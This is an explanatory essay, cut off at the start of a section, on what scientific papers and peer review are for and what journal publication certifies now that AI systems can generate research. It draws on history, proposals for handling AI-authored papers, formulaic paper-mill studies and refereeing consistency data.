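# What scientific papers are for, and what publication certifies, now that AI can do research

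## What is a scientific paper expected to do?

A scientific paper is a written report of research that presents a claim to other researchers, with the evidence or argument for it. Most papers appear in journals or conference proceedings. Before accepting a paper, a journal's editor usually sends the manuscript to a few specialists in the field, called referees, who advise on whether to publish it and what the author should change. This assessment is called peer review. Many authors also post the manuscript on a public website without waiting for the referees, and this version is called a preprint. Much of the reason for posting early is to secure priority, which means recognition as the first to have made a discovery.

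Until recently only people could write papers, but AI systems can now do much of the writing and the research behind it. Research is AI-generated if an AI system did most of the reasoning, experiments or writing, whoever is named as the author. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and some seventeen million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. There was no paper, but within a day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified the proof as correct. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding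 it. Whether anything is missing from such a release depends on what papers are for.

### Aims, functions and motives

People who argue about the purpose of papers are often answering different questions, such as what science aims at, what publication does for science, or why a particular person publishes.

There is no settled view of what science aims to do. Taubert and Weingart, in *Changes in Scientific Publishing*, take its main aim to be producing and testing new claims to truth. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding more than proofs. An engineer or a physician might care most about prediction and control, and a taxpayer about public benefit. Progress towards one of these aims usually brings progress towards the others, but not always. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for over a thousand years using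 a false model of the heavens. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any flat map, but their proof relied on a computer check too long for anyone to do by hand, so mathematicians learned that the claim was true without gaining much insight into why.

A function of publication is an effect it has on research as a whole, whether or not authors have that effect in mind. Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in London in 1665, hoped it would earn him a living, but it also circulated scientific news. Grigori Perelman posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. He never submitted them to a journal, and he later refused both the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize. Rewards don't seem to have motivated him, but his preprints still gave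 other mathematicians the proof.

Alberts (2004), in *Introductory Remarks*, written when he was president of the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes a report that calls publishing a "quid pro quo" in which authors receive credit in exchange for disclosing their findings. Credit is the author's motive. The paper's function is disclosure, which lets others verify and extend the work, and its aim, for Alberts, is the benefit that the public expects from the research it pays for.

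Confusing the questions leads to bad arguments. Scientists publish for credit, but it does not follow that the purpose of publication is to give credit. An AI system's results may still be useful even though the system has no career.

### The four functions

The standard account of what publication does comes from Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts of the University of Twente, who set it out in 1997. Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, restate it with four functions:

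- Registration fixes who made a claim and when, so that the author can assert priority.
- Certification is a judgement, usually through peer review, that the claim deserves a place in the field's stock of knowledge.
- Dissemination, which Roosendaal and Geurts call awareness, brings the claim to the people who might use it.
- Archiving preserves the claim so that later researchers can find it and build on it.

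They treat registration and certification as functions for authors, and awareness and archiving as functions for readers. They state the conflict between the two groups as a law: "Authors want to publish more, readers want to read less."

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through all four. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat asserted in the seventeenth century, is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles registered his claim by announcing a proof in June 1993, after which everyone in the field knew whose claim it was and when he had made it. Ordinarily, the date on which the journal receives the manuscript registers the claim, as *Rethinking Scholarly Communication* (Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues, 2004) explains. Certification took longer, because Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap in the argument,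 and Wiles needed about a year, and Richard Taylor's help, to repair it. Dissemination followed in May 1995, when the proof, now in two papers, filled an issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*. Subscribing libraries archived the proof by keeping the issue on their shelves.

The case went well, but it still shows that registration and certification can apply to different versions of an argument. The version Wiles registered in 1993 was not quite the one the journal certified in 1995. If someone else had closed the gap in the proof in the meantime, mathematicians would have had to decide how to divide credit for the theorem.

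Certification is the hardest of the four to define, because writers use the word for judgements of very different strength. For Van de Sompel and colleagues, it establishes that a claim is valid. Taubert and Weingart describe it as recognition that a contribution belongs to the collective state of knowledge. Roosendaal and colleagues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that acceptance marks a statement as worth further criticism but does not guarantee its truth in the short or long term. A journal that prints a false but interesting paper has therefore done its job by Roosendaal's definition but failed by Van de Sompel's. A workable middle position is that certifying a claim means recognising the result as sound enough to rely on, which is separate from judging the person who produced it.

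### What the list leaves out

Universities use papers to decide whom to hire and promote, and none of the four functions covers this directly, so Van de Sompel and colleagues list a fifth, rewarding. In practice, the reward depends on the class of journal a researcher publishes in and how often other authors cite the work. Van de Sompel and colleagues credit this function, like the other four, to Roosendaal and Geurts, but Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2001) name only four, as does their article of the following year.

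Taubert and Weingart explain how a paper affects the way its author is judged. Colleagues evaluate the paper's claim and credit the author if they find it good. Citations add to the author's reputation, and many such reputations form a hierarchy. This hierarchy affects what gets read, because researchers with too much to read start with names they trust, which makes those names even more likely to be noticed. Ministries, companies and newspapers can't follow the technical argument, so they use the same hierarchy to decide whom to fund or quote.

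Taubert and Weingart think the four functions jointly make this possible, so they see no need for a fifth. That defence works only while a paper is good evidence about its author. A manuscript can be dated, pass review, reach its readers and be archived, and so fulfil all four functions, yet reveal nothing about the abilities of the person who signed it, in which case a hiring committee would be making a mistake by relying on it.

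Papers also train researchers. A doctoral student learns what counts as an adequate argument partly by writing a paper and having a stranger object to it. Some of this teaching came through refereeing early on. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) describes how the physicist George Gabriel Stokes, a secretary of Britain's Royal Society for more than thirty years, wrote to authors, paraphrasing the referees' useful comments and adding suggestions of his own.

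*A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022), a study of 350 years of the Royal Society's archives, gives a much longer list of what a journal might do. It includes building careers, making money for the owner, enhancing the reputation of the sponsoring institution, holding researchers accountable to the public and creating a community of readers with shared interests. The *Transactions* served all of these purposes at some time, but never all at once. This counts against treating any short list, including the list of four, as the essence of a journal.

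### How the functions came together

Before journals existed, mathematicians could show that they had a method by using it in public. Around 1515, Scipione del Ferro found a way to solve one type of cubic equation and told almost nobody. Antonio Fior, who had learned the method from him, challenged Niccolò Tartaglia in 1535 to a contest of thirty problems. Tartaglia worked out a general method independently and solved them all, while Fior solved none. The contest certified Tartaglia's ability without teaching onlookers his method. A century later, Marin Mersenne relayed letters and challenges among Europe's mathematicians. Fukui notes that a correspondent could still prove his knowledge by solving a well-chosen problem while keeping the method private.

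The first learned journals, the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and Oldenburg's *Transactions*, both appeared in 1665. Fyfe and colleagues call it a myth that Oldenburg established all four functions at once, a popular story that the Royal Society's president repeated at the journal's anniversary in 2015. In Oldenburg's day natural philosophers registered their discoveries elsewhere, nobody refereed papers before publication, and the journal only slowly became part of the archival record. Oldenburg printed what interested him, including book news and his own correspondence.

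The Royal Society took formal control of the *Philosophical Transactions* only in 1752, after a satirist had mocked weak papers in the journal as though the Society had endorsed them. Its Council, sitting as a Committee of Papers, began voting on what to print, and the rules called for a secret ballot without discussion. Until 1957, the Society also printed a notice in the journal that its established rule was "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject". For two centuries, then, the Society selected papers but formally declined to vouch for their contents, though readers may well have taken acceptance as an endorsement anyway.

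Written referee reports began in the 1830s. In 1831 William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society should report on each paper and that the Society should publish their signed report. In *Peer Review*, Baldwin (2020) recounts that Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it and struggled to draft a report both would sign. The Society soon stopped publishing the reports and kept them as confidential advice. Referees at that time warned the editor about anything embarrassing, but they were not necessarily expected to judge whether the findings were true.

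Historians disagree about how much of this was new. Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, rejects the idea that Whewell invented peer review and cites the Royal Society's Council minutes of March 1665. Baldwin mentions an Edinburgh medical society that in 1731 sent papers to the members who knew the subject best, but she counts this as prehistory because such vetting was informal and served mainly to protect a society's reputation. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as peer review. On either view, systematic refereeing by outside experts came long after the first journals.

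Journals took most of the nineteenth century to become dominant. *The Scientific Journal* (Csiszar, 2018) describes them around 1800 as marginal to elite science and sometimes distrusted. It describes their later position as a hard-won compromise shaped by politics, commerce and disputes over intellectual property. In 1800 a naturalist could claim a discovery in a lecture, a pamphlet or a newspaper. By 1900, Baldwin writes, researchers who wanted credit had to publish in a reputable journal, though it did not have to use referees. Journals had therefore become the place to register discoveries and earn credit for them before certification by referees was required.

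Refereeing stayed optional for a long time. In 1936 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. When the editor forwarded a critical referee's report, Einstein replied that he "had not authorized you to show it to specialists" and took the paper elsewhere. His surprise was reasonable, since the journal had printed his equally provocative paper with Boris Podolsky and Rosen without consulting a referee. *Nature* adopted systematic outside refereeing only in 1973. Baldwin says in a Scholarly Kitchen interview, *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), that she first thought *Nature* was an exception, but then found many commercial journals that did not referee every paper until well into the 1970s or even the 1980s.

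The change came about partly because the number of papers grew until editors could no longer judge them all, and partly because of politics. In 1975 members of the US Congress attacked grants made by the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, and one member demanded to see the referees' reports. Scientists wanted experts to keep making these decisions, and they defended peer review as indispensable to science. Baldwin argues that by the end of the Cold War, work had to be peer reviewed to be scientifically respectable. Part of what the public now expects of "peer-reviewed" research therefore dates from a dispute over who should control research money.

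These functions began to separate soon after the journal system had brought them all together. In 1991 physicists started posting manuscripts on the server now called arXiv, which made them public at once. Van de Sompel (2000) concluded that such a preprint provides registration and awareness, but no certification, archiving or reward. Four years later he and his colleagues judged that the server had acquired a basic form of certification, because established researchers had to endorse newcomers and volunteers filtered submissions. They also saw some archiving, through copies on separately run machines. Reward still came from the journals. Van de Sompel and his colleagues thought the functions had been bundled largely because of the medium. Printing on paper left little room for different parties to perform different functions, so publishers performed all of them except archiving, which libraries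 everywhere did in parallel.

### Five accounts of what papers are for

If the functions can separate, it makes sense to ask which of them matters most. There are five main answers.

- On the transmission account, a paper exists mainly to pass knowledge to readers.
- On the competence account, publication matters mainly as evidence of what the author can do.
- On the credit account, publication is how science rewards discovery and so directs researchers' effort.
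- On the understanding account, research succeeds only when people come to understand something better.
- On the community account, papers exist to sustain criticism, cooperation and training among researchers.

While papers took a lot of work to produce, hardly anyone had to choose among the five purposes, because a person working something out and writing it down served them all. An author generally had to understand a hard problem to write a sound paper on it, so the finished paper showed that he or she did. Rewarding the paper therefore also rewarded the work behind it, and the amount of work required kept the number of manuscripts within what referees could read.

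AI removes much of the work of producing a paper. Suppose a student submits a correct and useful paper that an AI system produced and that the student cannot explain. A reader who only wants the result loses nothing, but an employer who takes the paper as a sign of the student's ability is misled, and it is unclear whether anyone understands more than before. Refereeing also combines separate tasks. Fukui counts five things that an editor implicitly asks a mathematics referee to judge: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the author says it proves, whether the result matters, whether others can follow it, and, by extension, who should get the credit and the jobs. Lean's kernel settles the first completely and helps with the second, but people still have to judge the other three.

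Scarce attention makes it difficult to keep all five accounts and let each reader pick. Roosendaal and colleagues expected in 2002 that faster digital publishing would strain certification and increase the pressure to publish without it, though they were considering only quicker distribution of papers written by people. When manuscripts take almost no effort to produce, editors and referees must reject more of them and need grounds for doing so. An editor who judges only whether the result is correct and useful has sided with the transmission account, while one who rejects the student's paper because the student cannot defend it has put competence or understanding first.

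## Is a paper mainly a way to pass on knowledge?

A chemist wants to know whether an enzyme breaks down a particular plastic, and she finds a paper with the answer, the measurements and a method she can follow. On the transmission account, the paper has served its purpose. The strongest form of this account is that a paper's origin does not matter if its content is true, new and clearly stated. An AI-generated paper would then deserve the same treatment as an identical one by a professor, because the chemist would learn the same thing from either.

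### The case for publishing excellent papers by AI

Three philosophers defend this view for their own field. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, which the journal *Inquiry* published in 2025, argue roughly as follows:

1. The main purpose of a journal is to disseminate excellent papers, meaning papers that are original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful.
2. How a paper came into being has no bearing on whether it is excellent.
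3. An AI system may be able to write an excellent paper.
4. If one does, journals should strongly consider publishing it.

"Strongly consider" means that editors should judge a paper mainly on its quality, not on who wrote it. Some journals could still accept only papers by humans, just as some now accept only papers by undergraduates.

Eva and colleagues support the first premise by pointing to journals' mission statements and to the question referees ask themselves, whether the paper is excellent. They support the second with a thought experiment. Bob wakes to find that he has written an excellent philosophy paper in his sleep, and he sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened. The referees and editors accept it before reading the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most readers to agree that the journal should still publish the paper, and they would say the same if Bob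 had thrown his laptop down the stairs and the paper had appeared on the screen. The third premise is an assumption, but it looks safer now than it did in 2025 because *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has knowingly published an article that Claude mostly wrote (Goldstein, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*).

An obvious alternative to the view that papers are mainly for passing on knowledge is that journals help universities find good researchers. Suppose Bob builds his career on papers he writes in his sleep, but is a terrible philosopher while awake. His publications would mislead a hiring committee. Eva and colleagues answer that this is the committee's problem, because editors don't consider what a paper will do for its author's career. They add that people would probably still want something like journals even if nobody needed a job.

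This shows that journals would serve a purpose even if no one's career depended on publishing. But identifying good researchers may still be more than a minor function of journals now, even if editors never think about it.

The sleepwriting case also depends on Bob's paper being philosophy. A reader can check his argument from the page, as with a mathematical proof. If Bob had sleepwritten a report of a clinical trial, it would be worthless however well it read, because there was no trial. Eva and colleagues rely on this difference when they discuss unreliable authors. They say that television viewers have to take a pundit's word for things, but a philosophy article is supposed to contain the proof of its claims. Readers of an experimental paper, by contrast, have to trust that certain events took place in a laboratory, so it matters a good deal whether anyone was there to observe them.

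Eva and colleagues also want people to stay involved, so their Sponsorship Model requires at least one person to vouch for the quality of every AI-generated paper. For example, two logicians might have an AI system survey a large literature, check the manuscript and its citations as they would check a colleague's, and submit it openly as AI work. Referees then review it as usual. The journal also limits the number of such papers. It might cap how many it reviews each year, allow each philosopher one sponsorship a year, require three sponsors for each paper, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work to that journal for a year.

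The limit is there because an AI system that can write one excellent paper can probably write many, and these could crowd people out of the journals. Eva and colleagues doubt that even this would stop people doing philosophy. Philosophers would still teach, argue and write, and most of them already compete for space with a few brilliant colleagues. Eva and colleagues don't think it matters whether a person or an AI wrote a paper, but they do think it matters who the paper is for. They seem more worried about philosophy that people can't follow than about crowded journals. If AI systems did all the refereeing as well, journals might fill up with terminology and problems remote from anything human philosophers care about.

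### Someone to hold responsible

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, reaches a similar conclusion in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, a commentary from July 2026. He describes authors who now submit two or three full-length manuscripts a week on unrelated topics. He thinks a journal's function is to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution, which is not quite the same as disseminating it. But he agrees that a manuscript's origin is irrelevant to that judgement, and points out that many journals already hide authors' names from referees for this reason.

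He also thinks editors could not reliably check how a paper was produced. Software for detecting AI prose is unreliable, light editing defeats it, and it misclassifies the writing of people whose first language is not English. Editors also cannot verify authors' statements about their use of AI. Schuklenk argues that a journal instead needs a guarantor, a named person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. He would leave hiring committees to work out who deserves the credit.

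A sponsor and a guarantor have much the same role, but under different rules. The Sponsorship Model applies only to papers that their sponsors declare as AI-generated, and it limits the number of those papers. Schuklenk's warrant covers every submission, so nobody has to establish who or what wrote the text, but it doesn't limit how many warrants one person can sign.

Eva and colleagues do not think accountability is strictly necessary. They point out that journals publish pseudonymous papers, and that no editor would withdraw an accepted paper just because its author had died and could no longer be held accountable. But such cases are rare, and a journal can tolerate a few papers without an accountable author more easily than hundreds.

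The guarantor idea is vulnerable because a guarantor whom nobody can trace has nothing to lose by signing. In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article with fabricated references, which an article in *Bioethics* had exposed. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) reports Johann Go's observation that the author had submitted it from a French Yahoo email address. In an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, Schuklenk describes his own journal receiving a batch of apparently machine-generated submissions whose authors frequently gave false university affiliations. Editors would therefore have to check who their guarantors are, though this is much easier than working out who wrote a sentence.

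A signature may also guarantee little even when the person signing is real and honest. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) warns that agreeing with a text while reading it is very different from producing one. A guarantor can find fake references by looking up every one, but can much more easily miss a questionable assumption in a fluent paragraph.

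### What papers leave out

The argument so far assumes that a good paper contains what its author knows. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) said that it is a fraud because it misrepresents the thinking that led to the work, not because it gets the facts wrong. He said that biologists present their results as if the facts had arrived in an empty mind, then pretend to wonder, in a discussion section at the end, whether the facts mean anything. Medawar argued that scientists begin with a guess, which determines the experiments they do and the observations they count as relevant. He wanted papers to put the discussion first and scientists to admit that hypotheses come from imagination.

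When an author tidies up the story behind a result, the effect depends on the reader. Someone who needs only a compound's melting point loses nothing. A student who hopes to learn how people make discoveries gets the wrong idea. A reader weighing the evidence may also be misled, because a pattern the author predicted is usually better evidence than one the author found by searching, and the tidied story can hide which it was.

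Medawar's charge also weakens one argument for keeping AI out of scientific writing. In *Why Scientific Papers Should Still Be Written by Humans*, the blogger tsp (2026) accepts that AI prose may become flawless but thinks science would still lose something, because papers also record how people organise and explain what they know. If everyone passes their drafts through the same few models, unusual explanations become rarer, and later models trained on those papers make them rarer still. That may well happen, but if Medawar was right, the conventional paper was already a poor record of scientific thinking, and preserving laboratory notebooks might be better.

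Sometimes a reader cannot use the result at all without the missing material. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. Laboratories learned to build the laser by visiting or telephoning one that already had it, or through a transfer of staff.

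Some authors deliberately withheld details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other omissions were innocent, because the builders did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of the lead between a heavy capacitor and the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laser saw that a metal frame held the capacitor up close to the electrode. Builders could also be too careful. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve it had been given, while an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

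Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners do not, or cannot, write down. Collins argues that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules, and that it may be impossible even in principle to state them. The laser case supports a weaker claim, that an author can't write down a detail before noticing that it matters. Once someone has realised that the lead must be short, a single sentence can pass that on.

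Even computational research can be hard to pass on, although authors can hand over their data and code. From 2011 the journal *Science* required its authors to do so on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma tested the policy in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018), using a random sample of 204 papers. They obtained data and code for 44% of the papers and could reproduce the findings of 26%. *Replicability or reproducibility?* reports that only 24 papers provided the material themselves, so the team requested it for the other 180. About a quarter of the authors contacted never replied, and others asked for reasons or made promises they did not keep.

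Reproducing a finding here means getting the same result from the same data and code. For more than half of the papers, the team had nothing to run, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of the findings were false. But a reader who wanted to check such a paper, or build directly on its calculations, usually couldn't. Having the code isn't always enough either. *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* cites a test of more than 9,000 archived scripts in the programming language R, in which 74% failed to run without error in a clean environment.

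### Accurate papers that waste readers' time

Even a paper that leaves nothing out takes time to read, so a large number of papers can burden readers. The best-documented example is the surge in papers based on NHANES, a US government survey that interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. The data are public, and free software extracts them automatically. A researcher can pick one factor, such as vitamin D, and one illness, such as depression, test whether they are associated, and write up the result using a template. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers of this kind in their *PLOS Biology* study, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*.

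| Year of publication | Single-factor NHANES papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, up to 9 October | 190 |

Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI-assisted workflows contributed, perhaps used by paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who want publications. They inferred this from the pattern and did not measure anyone's use of AI. The first jump came in 2022, before most researchers had heard of ChatGPT, so AI writing tools are probably not the whole explanation.

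Many of the reported links may be flukes. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so anyone who tests enough pairs will find some by luck. Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to some factor, from muscle mass to overactive bladder. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing 28 hypotheses at once, only 13 of the links stayed significant. They concede that it is hard to say how many hypotheses to correct for. But each paper could report its own calculation accurately and still mislead anyone who didn't know about the other tests.

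Duplicate papers are an even clearer waste. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and the same outcome as another paper in the set. The count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. One pairing appeared six times in a single year. The researchers also had language models rewrite published papers with altered numbers. This produced three manuscripts, each in about two hours, that stayed below the warning thresholds of a leading plagiarism checker.

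These papers can mislead readers as well as bore them. One careful study found that the link between vitamin D and depression in the NHANES data disappears after adjustment for diet quality and food security. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that report the link anyway, and these have 30 citations in total, while the careful study has two. A reader who goes by the number of papers or citations will get the wrong answer. Such papers also burden referees. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the processes of some journals.

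A defender of the transmission account can fairly reply that these papers fail its own test, since duplicates are not new and misleading statistics are not accurate. But the account also needs to require that a paper be worth its readers' time. A paper linking depression to some obscure blood marker might be accurate, new and clearly written, and still not be worth the hours it takes to referee.

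This condition makes a paper's origin relevant again. Knowing who wrote a paper adds little once someone has read it closely and checked its argument, but it can help them decide whether to read it at all. Daily Nous argues that human authorship is some evidence that a philosophical text deserves attention. The strength of that evidence depends on how good AI systems are, and in some fields a system's name may become a better reason to read a paper than the name of an unknown human author. The Sponsorship Model already relies on origin in this way, since it rations only AI-generated papers.

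### Papers for machine readers

A shortage of attention seems less serious if machines do the reading. Researchers already use AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to search the literature, rerun analyses and extend published methods. An agent can read far more papers than a person can, but it runs into the same omissions. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) attributes these omissions to authors writing for their peers rather than for anyone who has to reproduce the work.

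*RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning papers. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% of those for which it had to train the model itself, and 12% of those without code. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), 11 of 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature* had at least one gap or ambiguity that left it unclear how to get from the data to the published number. Agents did better in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), where they recovered many social-science results from the text and data alone. Many of the discrepancies came from choices that the papers had not fully specified, such as which data to exclude. Omissions explain only some of the failures, since the agents in *RECLAIM* failed on most papers even when they had the code, data and trained model.

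Lu and Qi (2026), in *Agentic Publication Protocol*, propose to publish the missing material with the paper. They complain that a conventional paper suits only one kind of reader, is hard to correct and often lacks the data and code needed to reproduce it. It also omits know-how, such as which script produced which figure, which settings matter and which approaches failed. Under their protocol, released in June 2026, the publication is a public repository, meaning a folder that keeps a record of every change. It has three layers:

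- The human layer contains the manuscript, a guide and a licence, along with any code, data and setup instructions.
- The agent layer is an instruction file that tells a reader's AI agent what the paper claims, where everything is and how to rerun the work.
- The release layer ties the publication to one exact snapshot of the folder and records the checks it passed and the authors' approval.

A reader can then ask an agent to explain a derivation, regenerate a figure or suggest a follow-up project, and the agent works from the authors' files.

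The protocol supplements the paper. Every repository has exactly one official manuscript, which remains authoritative. Lu and Qi want papers to keep recording discoveries and establishing credit and priority, and the fixed snapshot helps because it shows exactly what the authors claimed. They also want to preserve know-how that would otherwise be lost. One optional tool picks out important decisions and dead ends from the authors' conversations with AI agents, and the authors screen these before release.

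The evidence that this helps readers is thin so far. Lu and Qi put the same questions about 11 quantum physics papers to an agent using their format and to an ordinary agent that had the original files. An AI judge preferred the answers from the agent using their format every time, but by a small margin, 9.25 out of 10 against 8.50 on average. Lu and Qi had already used six of the 11 papers to improve the format, and they didn't test whether anyone could build on the work.

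In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) go further and propose treating the narrative paper as a by-product, one summary of a record that stores the reasoning, the code, the raw results and a branching history of what the researchers tried. They cite Medawar, and a record of failures addresses his complaint better than moving the discussion section would. In their tests, agents correctly answered 93.7% of questions about a piece of research when given this format, compared with 72.4% when given the paper and its code. The rate of successful reproduction rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Records of failed attempts sped up work on open-ended problems, but could also keep a capable agent from trying something different.

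Both formats suit research that happens on a computer, where logs can capture nearly every step. They would have been less useful for building the TEA laser, because nobody could have put the length of the lead in an instruction file before realising that it mattered, although a photograph of the apparatus might have helped. The protocol also lets authors decide how much to share, so a laboratory that wants to keep its advantage can leave out its best know-how.

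Treating the written paper as optional raises a different worry. Requarth (2026), in *The next unit of science*, argues that scientists often discover while struggling to write up their results what those results mean, or that one does not follow from another. If he is right, generating the narrative automatically may leave science with less knowledge to pass on.

### What AI-generated research would have to provide

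If a paper is mainly a way to pass on knowledge, then it doesn't matter whether an AI generated it, as long as it is accurate, new, easy to find and worth reading.

What readers need to establish a paper's accuracy depends on where the evidence is. They can check a philosophical argument from the page, and Lean's kernel can check a formal proof. For an experiment or a data analysis, readers also need the data, the code and a person who will answer for both. AI-generated research could be easier to check than most human papers have been, because an agent's log can show how many analyses it tried before getting a significant result.

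A paper counts as novel only if its content is new. Plagiarism software compares wording, so it can't detect that five other papers have already reported the same correlation in different words. A person or an AI system has to compare the claims themselves.

A correct result passes on knowledge only if someone finds it. Requarth describes OpenEval, a system from Lior Pachter's group at the California Institute of Technology that extracted nearly two million claims from about 16,000 papers in the journal *eLife*. It connected two papers on how links between brain cells weaken that didn't cite each other because they dealt with different circuits. Together they suggest that the same receptor plays different roles in different circuits, which neither paper could show alone.

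Worth is the hardest of the four to judge, and probably the one AI changes most. A paper saves readers very little work if any of them could get the same result in a few minutes by asking the same system the same question. It can save them much more when the result took hundreds of failed attempts. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on research-engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for about 90% of the cost, so a paper that reports the failed attempts along with the result could save the next group most of its budget.

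## What does publication show about whether a result is correct?

Most people who rely on a paper never check it. They assume that the referees did, and they treat acceptance by a journal as a sign that the result is sound. How good a sign it is depends on how referees review a manuscript.

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to find out what publication shows about correctness, because a referee can repeat the work by reading the proof. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and about 100 referees' reports.

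### What mathematics referees check

His interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, while referees in other disciplines report two to six. Some had spent 50 hours on a single paper, and one remembered doing nothing else for six weeks. Refereeing is so much work that editors usually ask only one person to do it.

Referees of mathematics papers seldom read a proof line by line. They look for the structure of the argument, pick out the steps that seem new or suspicious, and work through those in detail. They may take a step for granted if it looks like a standard technique. They rarely find a plain mistake. More often they get stuck and ask the author to explain, and the author supplies a fuller argument or, occasionally, withdraws the paper. Katz's questions about Wiles's proof exposed its gap in much the same way.

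Referees also usually know who wrote a paper, and they read an established mathematician's work less closely than that of someone who has just finished a doctorate, unless the established mathematician is working in an unfamiliar area. This saves time, and a good record is real evidence, but relying on it also lets some errors through. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes his explanation that hardly anyone checks a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove point out that other mathematicians then use the result without checking it either. In their survey, which Greiffenhagen cites, only about half of 13 editors expected referees to check every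 detail of a proof.

The editors still value refereeing, which one interviewee said "adds a bit of certainty". But they hold the author responsible for correctness, because the author knows the argument far better than anyone else. One editor put the author's responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Someone who submits an AI system's proof without being able to follow it can't take on the author's responsibility. The referee is then the first person to examine the argument, although refereeing assumes that the author has already done so.

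How much checking a paper gets also depends on the journal. Editors of top journals first ask senior mathematicians for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance, and look for someone to check the proof only if those opinions are favourable (Greiffenhagen 2023). A rejection from such a journal may therefore have nothing to do with correctness. Several editors thought that minor journals do hardly any refereeing, although one pointed out that referees there get fewer requests and may have more time. An editor who has held a paper for months and then receives a sketchy report may just publish the paper.

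### Would another committee decide the same way?

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice measured how much the decision to accept a paper depends on who makes it. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the referees into two committees and had both independently judge the same 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%.

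Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so most of the agreement was about what to reject. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The decisions were more consistent than a lottery, though not by as much as authors might hope. In 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and again each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

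These experiments measured consistency, not correctness. Much of the disagreement may have been about whether a paper was interesting, and two committees can agree on a paper and both miss the same error. Cortes and Lawrence later followed up on the 2014 submissions and found that referees' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers, though higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. On that evidence, acceptance mainly shows that a few referees saw nothing badly wrong.

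### Published but not accepted, accepted but not published

In mathematics, a result becomes part of the field's knowledge when other mathematicians have studied it and are willing to use it. This usually happens around or after publication, but sometimes one happens without the other.

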